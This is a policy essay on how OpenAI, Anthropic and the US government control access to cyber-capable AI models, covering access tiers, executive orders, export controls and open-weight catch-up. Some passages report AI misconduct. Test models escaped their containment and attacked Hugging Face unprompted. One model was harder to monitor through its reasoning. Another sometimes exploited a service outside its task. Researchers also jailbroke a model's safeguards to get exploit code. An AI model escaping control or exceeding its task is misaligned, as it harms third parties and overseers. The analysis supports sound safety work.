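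The models' refusals still depend heavily on the tier. OpenAI built an internal test from requests for advanced help, such as getting around a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for an ordinary user and 2.0% for a Blue user, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose these requests because they are hard cases, so the results are little guide to the routine work for which it designed Blue. But they do show that broad access, as OpenAI practises it, hardly extends to attack techniques. Most of the thousands of verified users get a model that is easier to work with, and far fewer get one that will help with attacks.

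The limits on Red access have also loosened. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would keep blocking malicious activities, including credential theft, even for verified defenders. In August it published a sample request for a tool that would get past the protections on a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies, which can keep a user logged in to a website. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A professional tester can have a good reason to want such a tool, but a promise to keep blocking certain activities offers less assurance if the next model allows them.

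### One known flaw, three answers

OpenAI illustrated the May levels with an example involving a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that had been public since December 2025. In the example, a user asked for a working exploit with documentation. A defender might want this to check that a repair had worked.

The public version of GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit. In one version of the answer, a filter flagged the conversation and pointed the user to the access programme. In another, the model declined but offered to help identify systems running an affected version and to write rules to detect an attack. A verified defender who made the same request got the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

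The user then asked the models to run the exploit against a live website. The model with verified access refused and offered to check systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the website and tested it on the demonstration server. OpenAI thus drew the line between its two upper levels roughly where it was in the differential access framework a year earlier.

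The request that OpenAI printed contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack that website, so the only assurance came from the earlier decision to approve the user. OpenAI wrote that wider access requires more confidence about "who is using the model", what they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. An identity check can establish who the user is, and a company's security record may give some idea of how far to trust it, but neither shows that a particular website has agreed to be attacked at a particular time. A developer could ask for proof of permission before each test, but professional testers run so many tests that the checks would bring back much of the delay the programme is meant to remove.

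Identity checks are still useful, and they probably deter ordinary criminals fairly well. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid an account that is tied to his name and a hardware key and records his requests, especially if he can run an open-weight model at home. The checks are weaker against a foreign intelligence service that can set up a plausible security company, and against an employee of an honest company who decides to misuse his access. Admitting more organisations makes it more likely that a developer will give access to one of these two.

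### When the best models moved up a tier

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It therefore had to decide whether verified defenders would still get its best model now that the model was much more dangerous. OpenAI split the release. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the version for general users could do defensive work, but OpenAI did not make all of Astra's cyber capabilities equally accessible. Campus Technology also reported that Astra was better aligned overall but, under some adversarial conditions, harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which complicates an access scheme that relies on monitoring.

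By the end of November, access depended on both the tier and the model:

| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
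| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In August, Blue members could use OpenAI's best released general model without its filters. By November, they used GPT-6.2 Astra under the same safeguards as the public. The August announcement also said that approved individuals and organisations could have Blue or Red, but the November rules limited individual applicants to Blue. OpenAI can argue that these changes follow its principle that a more dangerous model calls for more trust. But an independent researcher who has passed the identity check gets fewer refusals only on models less capable than OpenAI's best.

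The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point if those models are nearly as capable as the best ones. If the open models are some way behind, GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals may be as good as what the attackers have or better, and the complaint is mostly about not having the newest tool.

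OpenAI meanwhile kept arguing for broad access. Its blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as "a defender's window", a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It calls on governments to require developers, the services that host models, the companies that deploy them and their users to secure the systems they control. It also asks for help with decades-old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The blueprint also describes the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was running the models involved with reduced safeguards so that it could test them fully, and they got around the controls meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. This bears on the risk of broad access because a Red customer also runs models with reduced safeguards, usually with less experience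 of containing them than OpenAI has.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is partly a response to this. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports a test in which the model could exploit a service outside its assigned task. It held back in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in all runs with them. About 7 failures in 10,000 runs is low for a single user, but failures would add up across thousands of users if they left the instructions out. The test also measures only whether the model goes beyond its assigned task, so it doesn't cover users who falsely claim permission to test a system.

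In May, OpenAI's top tier differed mainly in that the model refused less. The new GPT-6 Cyber is also more skilled. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI released it first to selected Red customers and plans to offer it to the rest. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI requires extra identity checks and more frequent check-ins when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Approved customers must also send requests from network addresses on an agreed list. Few defenders will meet all these requirements soon, so OpenAI's highest level of access is, too, limited to a small group.

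Anthropic started from the opposite position and reached a similar policy in October, when it folded Glasswing into its three tiers. On paper, Anthropic is now more open in one respect, since individuals can apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI keeps its cyber models for businesses. But the tier names don't reliably indicate what each model will do, and Defense Access still blocks more than the tiers above it. In practice, the two companies disagree much less than they did in April.

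### What a hospital can do with access

Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence where it was most needed. They call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". These organisations survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so a small water utility may become worth attacking for the first time. This supports the premise of broad access, that any small group given access would leave out the weak targets, but it doesn't show that an OpenAI account would help them.

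Ee and Kraprayoon think three things have to happen, triage, translation and distribution. Triage means deciding whom to help first, because nobody can protect everything at once. One approach is to prioritize by reach and equip the cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers. Another is to prioritize by consequences and start with energy, water, transport and communications. They add that recovery time matters too, since an electricity grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

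Translation means turning a general model into a tool that suits a particular workplace. A water plant's staff can't let a model experiment on the pumps, so a national laboratory could first build a "digital twin", a software copy of the control system, where a tool can fail safely. Operators would then try the tool, report what doesn't work, and give it more freedom only as they came to trust it. ARPA-H, an American government agency for health research, is spending more than $40 million on a programme of this kind for hospitals. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital technology staff to build tools that find and patch flaws automatically. The researchers also want governments to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, because security companies have little reason to build for small customers with small budgets.

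Distribution means getting the tools installed and used. To do this, Ee and Kraprayoon want to send engineers to work inside these organisations, as the data-analysis company Palantir does with its defence customers. They also mention a proposal for a national service programme that would train people for this work and steer them to organisations that can't afford to hire them. Training takes years, so paying more would not produce enough skilled staff in time.

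The shortage of staff is the most direct argument against broad access. OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their security capabilities, and a hospital with two overworked technicians would have little to report. The review also favours applicants who can strengthen security for others, which is sensible but again gives security companies an advantage. If the hospital does get access, someone has to ask the model the right questions, judge its answers and test a repair without stopping the machines that patients need. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits for the company's products, but the hospital's scarcest resource is probably the time of people who understand its network.

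But the same shortage is also an argument, perhaps a stronger one, against limiting access to a small group, because every flaw the group fixes can become another update for the hospital's two technicians to install. Cloud services are an exception, because the provider installs the repair itself. With broad access, the technicians could at least use a model to decide which updates are urgent, if they know how to use it.

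Triage by reach favours starting with a few large suppliers. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let staff connect from home. A handful of manufacturers can repair such devices for everyone. Triage by consequences fits a small group less well, because a power company may matter a great deal but sell no software. Translation also requires operators to take part in the tests, so a group made up only of software makers could not do it alone. Anthropic's decision in June to admit power, water and healthcare organisations partly answered this objection.

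OpenAI has started to work on translation as well. It tested its safeguards in a controlled laboratory with Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems. Rob T. Lee of Dragos told Help Net Security that a model given almost no information about a mock power plant identified the industrial equipment and found two zero-days in the engineering software. The demonstration was impressive, but it is not yet a tool that an ordinary plant can run, and the same result would also help an attacker.

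OpenAI relies on intermediaries to reach organisations too small to use a model themselves. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate partner programme that puts the models into products and services security companies already sell. TechInformed warned that this shifts more of the responsibility for oversight onto the intermediaries. A provider that looks after 100 clinics has a way into all 100 networks, and attackers already abuse the remote-management tools that such providers use. The clinics are probably still safer with a competent provider than with none, but they would not be verified defenders themselves. They would depend on a company that OpenAI had approved, much as customers of the Glasswing members depend on those members.

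Broad access therefore does the most for competent people without an invitation, such as independent researchers, regional security firms and the response team of a mid-sized company. They can use a model the day they get it. They are also the most likely to end up in Daybreak Blue, with standard safeguards on the newest models.

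## The case for giving the state first claim

Under both Glasswing and Daybreak, a company mostly decided who got its best model. A government might reasonably object, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is useful for espionage and war, and protecting the country from both is the state's job. On this view, the government and armed forces should get such models before other customers and have a say in who gets them next.

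The state would have two separate roles, first user and gatekeeper, and a government could be good at one and bad at the other. As first user, the state runs a model on its own systems before anyone else can. As gatekeeper, it decides which other organisations may have the model, or helps the developer decide.

### Why the state might go first

Only the state can search some of the networks that matter most. Microsoft can look for flaws in Windows on behalf of all its customers, but it can't freely inspect how an air force has set up a classified network. Foreign intelligence services want to get into such networks, and they are among the attackers most likely to build or steal a comparable model early. In *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, a person familiar with defence officials' worries compared giving a hacker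 such a model to turning a conventional soldier into a special forces operator.

Governments also know things that software makers don't. An agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn which flaws attackers are using at the moment. A company with a thousand findings from a model has to guess which ones to repair first, and the agency could tell it, if it were willing to reveal what it knows. (It may not be, since it may be using some of the same flaws itself.)

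Finally, officials answer to law in a way that a company's managers do not. Courts can overturn their decisions, legislators can question them, and voters can replace the government they work for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes part of this, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The strength of the argument depends on the quality of the process, though, and secrecy weakens it because courts and voters can't judge decisions that are hidden from them.

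The United States in 2026 put both roles to the test, although much of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous officials.

### Who in Washington got Mythos, and when

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting and urged them to use the model on their own systems. The Treasury itself was still seeking access. On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia of the White House's Office of Management and Budget emailed the technology and security chiefs of the Cabinet departments. The Straits Times reports that his office was setting up protections so that agencies could begin to use Mythos, possibly in a modified version. Barbaccia did not promise access or give a date, but he told the chiefs to expect more information "in the coming weeks".

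The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic surveillance, was well ahead of them. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported on 19 April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over permitted military uses. AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), which summarises a press report, adds that the NSA was looking for flaws in Microsoft's products and other widely used software. The evidence is thin, but if the report is right, the NSA was partly repeating work that Microsoft, as a Glasswing member, could do with the same model. The extra search would make the software safer only if the NSA told Microsoft what it found.

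By the end of April the White House was also trying to influence who else got the model. Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies and organisations to the 50 or so that already had it. According to Futurism, administration officials told The Wall Street Journal that they opposed this on security grounds. One source said another reason was that more users would take up computing capacity and hamper the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic denied this, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint".

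A government advising on who should get access to a model can properly raise security concerns, but when it worries about capacity it is acting as a customer, and a customer who wants faster service is not a neutral judge of how many others the supplier should serve. If the source was right, the government's interest as a user was already affecting its advice on access. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as officials had reportedly opposed, so officials had either changed their minds or had no means of enforcing their view.

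Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model, though Anthropic had briefed the agency and more than 40 companies and organisations were using it. CISA would seem an obvious early user, because it helps to protect civilian agencies and advises the operators of banks, power plants and other infrastructure. Axios could not tell whether turmoil at the agency had contributed to its lack of access. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported proposed further cuts of up to $707 million and 766 jobs for the next year, but also signs in late May that the agency would start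 hiring again.

In early June, officials discussed having CISA scan other agencies' networks with Mythos, so that each agency would not need its own access. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) quotes a White House official who called CISA's access "imminent". DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the agency got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, nine weeks after the launch, but still had no clear guidance from the White House on what to do with it. CISA seems to have started work anyway, as an inside source quoted by CPO Magazine said that a CISA team was using the model to scan government software and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities.

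Other agencies complained that they had neither the model nor any instructions. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five unnamed people, most of whom blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. One described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, and another said nobody had briefed them on Mythos. Anthropic held its own briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May. While they waited, some chiefs asked private companies for help and worked on patching faster.

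One of the five people was less critical, saying that agencies would still have to check any flaws the model reported and decide what to do about them, and that some were readier for that than others. The cyber director's office had also lobbied for broader access in some cases. Andersen likewise warned of "a training curve".

The administration had not settled its policy. In late April it was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that officials had publicly backed away from a colleague's suggestion of safety reviews like an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines).

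One American intelligence agency used the model early, and much of the civilian government used it late. Anthropic is partly responsible because it chose the first members. But most of the obstacles that officials described were inside the government, and a legal right to the model would probably not have removed them. Giving the state priority may in practice favor the agencies that were already strongest.

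### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

To be worthwhile, first use by the state should turn up weaknesses that no company could have found. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

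Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays a more cautious account from the Associated Press, in which an unnamed US official said that Mythos identified weaknesses in "sensitive and secure" government systems during a testing exercise. This does not mean that anyone exploited them.

The two claims are very different. A model can identify a weakness by noticing a bad setting in a configuration file, but to break in it must get past the protections and reach the data or controls behind them. "Sensitive and secure" systems are also not the same as almost all classified ones. AISI's tests showed that results depend heavily on where a model starts and whether anyone is defending the network, and neither account gives these details. Warner was passing on what a general had said, and "broke into" is a natural summary of an exercise in which a model found ways in. The weaker claim is safer to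 rely on until the government publishes something.

But even the weaker claim supports first use. Apple or CrowdStrike could not have searched these government systems on their own initiative, and it is much better for the government to find the flaws than for a foreign intelligence service to find them. The official also said the exercise was part of Project Glasswing. The government could therefore test its secure systems as a member of a private programme, without any formal right to go first.

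### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump offered the government such a place at the front of the queue on 2 June, in Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

- **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The decision rests on a classified set of tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
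- **Early access.** A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by its own staff.
- **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get the model next.

The 30-day period precedes the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. The government could have a model a month before a company like Microsoft or Cisco. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. If competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic predicted, a full 30-day delay would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the time software makers have to repair shared code. The delay is easier to justify if the government passes on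 what it finds during the month.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would confirm vulnerabilities, keep different organisations from searching the same software twice, and decide which repairs and patches should come first. The order also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is the best version of the state's claim because it uses the government's knowledge of attacks to help defenders who would otherwise wait longest.

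Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies could still come to feel obliged to follow the arrangements. It also highlighted that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial products. Within ten days the government showed that it could stop a release without the voluntary process.

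### How the government shut down two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing members on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that it had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models available.

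The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it. Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive new technology to foreigners even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. One export control expert said the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access.

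Officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

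Administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios reported that they also said Anthropic had failed to take the concerns seriously. If a bypass gave the public the powers of Mythos 5, officials had good reason to act quickly. But Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of its tests, while the government's case reached the public mainly through officials' remarks. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

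Anthropic's tests are not conclusive either. The company chose them, and it had hundreds of millions of users to win back. A trick that produces something harmless on one task may also work on a more dangerous one, and after three days nobody could be sure that this one didn't. The best independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which had also reportedly tested Mythos in April. Its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards both as they were before the directive and after Anthropic improved them. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led him to act.

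The government retreated in two steps, the first on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex was much narrower than the Glasswing membership, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the organisations on it were American. For a few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public still had no access to Fable 5, the safer model.

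On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter setting out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day. It would give government partners early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, and its technical staff would help test them. It would also notify officials of serious jailbreaks, join the clearinghouse, and set aside people and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more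 often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Lutnick's formal controls lasted 18 days, but the government continued to influence membership after they ended. On 30 June only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when the other Glasswing members, at home and abroad, could regain access. OpenAI was in a similar position, though it was under no directive. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, the company had limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request, and the government approved those partners.

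As a gatekeeper, the government was able to take a model away from everyone within hours, but its judgement was less impressive. Its nationality rule ended up shutting out American defenders too. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, yet the directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted users who were meant to have a model with fewer safeguards. Supporters could reply that officials had to decide quickly about an unfamiliar danger, and that the pressure produced a stricter filter and firmer commitments. But officials might well have obtained both by asking for them during the tests before release.

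### Unpublished rules and a new task force

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, not the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. An organisation that doesn't know the criteria can't easily show that it meets them or contest a refusal.

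Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. During the 30-day review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. These are sensible precautions for a first user, since a stolen copy would defeat the purpose of the review. A covered model would have to be closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the framework did not clearly define the last two terms. The state could therefore delay models that companies already controlled, while comparable open-weight models, which anyone could download, would go unreviewed.

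It also left the NSA with two conflicting roles. The agency uses these models, and its director decides which ones fall under the government's early access. An intelligence agency may benefit when few outsiders have the tools to find flaws. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a model from defenders for this reason, but because the criteria are secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell. CAISI is better placed to judge models impartially because it does not spy on anyone, yet the order does not name it.

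On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge, and that the other three leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and jailbreaks and recommend better responses, including ones that use existing government powers. Two of the four come from intelligence and the Pentagon, and none comes from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

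Clayton has talked more about accidents than about access. In an interview on 17 October, he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wanted a system for reporting incidents promptly, and the task force was considering whether to make reports mandatory. As one example, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted through a State Department website during tests. Mandatory reports would give the government information that it now depends on companies to volunteer, but they would not determine who should get a model first.

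A statute could settle that, set public criteria and create a way to appeal decisions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan discussion draft, from around the time of the executive order, that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its creation to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

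## The case that restriction buys little time and shuts out defenders

Glasswing, Daybreak and the American government's 30-day review control models that a company keeps on its own servers, but they can't control an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. Critics of restriction therefore doubt that defenders get a useful head start. Separately, some argue that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, and others complain that safeguards stop honest defenders while attackers use other models.

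### How quickly others catch up

Anthropic's lead over its American rivals lasted a few weeks at most. AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview on 13 April and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. On the hardest hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level exercises, so a three-point difference means little. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 also solved a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview.

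Anthropic regained some of its lead in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack 6 times in 10 and GPT-5.5 completed it 3 times in 10 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). But AISI had already concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

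A second closed model doesn't arm attackers by itself, because OpenAI kept the weights and put safeguards on the public version. Attackers gain more from open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best of these 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI matched each open model to a closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

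CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, but thought the model was closer overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On 1 May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, about 8 months behind overall, whereas AISI put it 5 months behind on short cyber tasks. Open models seem to trail less in hacking than in overall capability.

A few months can still make a large difference in what a model can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI warned that its July estimate was not a prediction of whether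 open models would make the same jump.

Open models also cost less to run. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, though that won't help much if they all stall at the same point. Safeguards hardly interfered. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

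Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next leading open model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. In ExploitBench, a model is given a known vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and tries to turn it into a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the hardest step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average.

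Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, finishing one of its ten attempts. This came about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish any. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attempts. Its average result is probably a better guide than the single success. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In April AISI's averages had been 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, so Kimi K3 was roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model from February, which is consistent with AISI's estimate. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so the public couldn't use those models in the form tested. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

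Even Z.ai, a company that gives its models away, saw some use in a short delay. In August it announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

How far GLM-5.3 trails depends on whose test one believes. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports three results:

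- Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.
- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate and not identical assessment.

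Anthropic's result is the most worrying for supporters of restriction. If "Mythos" means the April version, an open model had almost caught up with it on that test in four or five months. Irregular's results suggest that the open model was still far behind September's best model.

The best closed models have kept improving too. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardened Zero Energy network. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security. A median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Defenders with full access to Astra were therefore again well ahead of anyone with an open model. Supporters of restriction can argue that each new closed model gives defenders a new head start.

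That is true, but an attacker needs only a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, not a better model than the defender's, and a model as good as Mythos Preview can find plenty of such flaws. How much the lag matters therefore depends mainly on how long flaws take to fix.

### Whether a few months are enough

Whether defenders can fix a flaw in time depends heavily on how soon attackers get a comparable model, as an example with invented repair times shows. A defender finds a flaw on day 0. The vendor takes 60 days to write a fix and customers take another 90 to install it, so the flaw is closed on day 150. The defenders finish in time if attackers get a comparable model after 7 months, on about day 210, but a month late if attackers get one after 4 months, on about day 120.

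The margin is the lag minus the sum of three things, which are the day of discovery, the days to write the fix and the days to install it. Changing one of them at a time gives:

| Illustrative case | Flaw closed | Attackers follow on day 210 | Attackers follow on day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on day 0, 60 days to fix, 90 to install | Day 150 | 60 days early | 30 days late |
| Found on day 30, same repair times | Day 180 | 30 days early | 60 days late |
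| Found on day 0, 60 days to fix, 30 to install | Day 90 | 120 days early | 30 days early |

The second row shows what would happen if software makers had to wait out the government's full 30-day review before starting. Even with a 7-month lag, defenders would have to find a flaw by day 60 to close it in time, unless they sped up repairs.

But restriction still reduces exposure when defenders fix the flaw late. If everyone had received the full model on day 0, attackers would have had 150 days to find and use the flaw. With a 4-month lag they have 30, which is four-fifths less. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of restriction, because few people propose a release without safeguards. The realistic alternative is a public release with them, as with GPT-5.5.

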